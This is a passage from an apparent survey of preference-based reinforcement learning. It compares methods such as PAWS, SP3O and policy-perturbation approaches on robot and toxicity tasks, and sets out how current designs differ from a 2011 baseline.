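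The same comparison provides little evidence in favour of policy labels. A method related to the one by Cho and colleagues reached 67% with 500 preferences, about the same as contrastive preference learning. The method by An and colleagues did far worse without its large collection of unranked runs, succeeding 9% of the time on one task and 1% on another.

Ten people also gave 50 answers each on two of the tasks. On the door-opening task, *PAWS* succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. The two were about equal on the button-pressing task.

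In the main tests, a program derived the preferences from the actions that a well-trained policy would have taken. These preferences would correctly favour reversing in the mountain car, but a person's might not. The data also suited the method, because each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so a good segment contained mostly good actions. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, because it then imitates both. The rank correlation with the expert's order of segments was only 0.22 for *PAWS*, although this was higher than the single-step version's 0.05.

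### Comparing whole policies again

Some recent work compares whole policies again. Zhang and Ying (ICLR 2025) make a small random change to a policy's weights and run both versions. Several judges compare the two runs. If 60% prefer the changed version, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an estimated lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The method repeats this with many random changes and moves the weights in the direction the judges preferred.

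This method resembles the Expert-Only search of 2011, because judges see every variant and no utility function filters out the poor ones. It has no learned reward to exploit, and it comes with a proof that it converges even when chance affects the runs. The guarantee is weak for large policies, because one term in it grows with the square of the number of weights and shrinks only with roughly the square root of the number of judgements per pair. Doubling the number of weights would therefore require about 16 times as many judgements per pair to keep that term the same.

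In *SP3O*, Zhang and Ying worked with Assmus to replace whole runs with segments. Their method estimates how a small change to the policy would affect its value by reweighting segments produced by an earlier version of the policy. It then adjusts the policy's weights directly, without trying random changes. They tested it on three simulated robots against the older method and two others that compare whole runs. The judge watched the same number of steps for the segment method as for those two, but only a little over half as many for the older method. The older method got worse on all three robots as the runs got longer. At the longest runs, the segment method did best on each robot with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried.

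These results depend on a judge that no person could match, a program that forecast the rest of each run by looking up what actually happened and gave 50 answers for every pair. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, the 100 policy updates would take more than 11 million answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get.

They also trained a language model to write less toxic text, comparing sentences instead of whole passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens, learning became faster with sentences and slower with whole passages. Toxicity suits comparisons of short pieces because a reader can usually recognise a toxic sentence without knowing how the passage ends.

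Another way to compare policies is to show the expert several runs of each. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines this as a separate kind of feedback, in which the expert says which of two sets of runs they prefer. For example, someone might watch two drivers on several trips and say which drives better. This reduces the influence of luck on the judgement, but the expert has to watch more. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses comparisons of single whole runs and studies how to find the best policy when the expert is imperfect and nobody knows in advance how the environment responds to actions. It describes learning as particularly challenging when feedback arrives only at the end of a run.

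### What current methods keep from 2011

The basic loop is still in use, though most of its components have changed. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes updating the policy and the learned reward in turn as the standard procedure. *UBP2* (2026) fits a reward to comparisons of segments and plans its exploration to get as much information as possible from a limited number of questions.

| Component | 2011 | Common now |
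|---|---|---|
| Utility function | weighted sum | neural network |
| Description of behaviour | time spent in each cluster of readings | states and actions, which the network reads directly |
| Improving the policy | random changes to its weights | reinforcement learning with gradients |
| Expert's judgements | a few dozen, on whole runs | hundreds or thousands, mostly on segments |

Christiano and colleagues attribute their changes to the tasks' complexity. The earlier methods controlled at most four joints or moved among a few states, and could use a weighted sum of hand-made features. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari games came without such features. The older design can still work when a task has few settings and people's time is scarce, as in the 2025 hip exoskeleton study described earlier.

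Some current methods do without the loop or the fitted utility. Direct preference optimisation has no separate utility function. *PAWS* has one, but in its experiments it learned from stored runs instead of demonstrating new ones. Those runs came from policies that other researchers' algorithms had already trained on the true reward, which is why plain imitation succeeded more than half the time. The 2011 robots, by contrast, had to produce their own first demonstrations from random weights.
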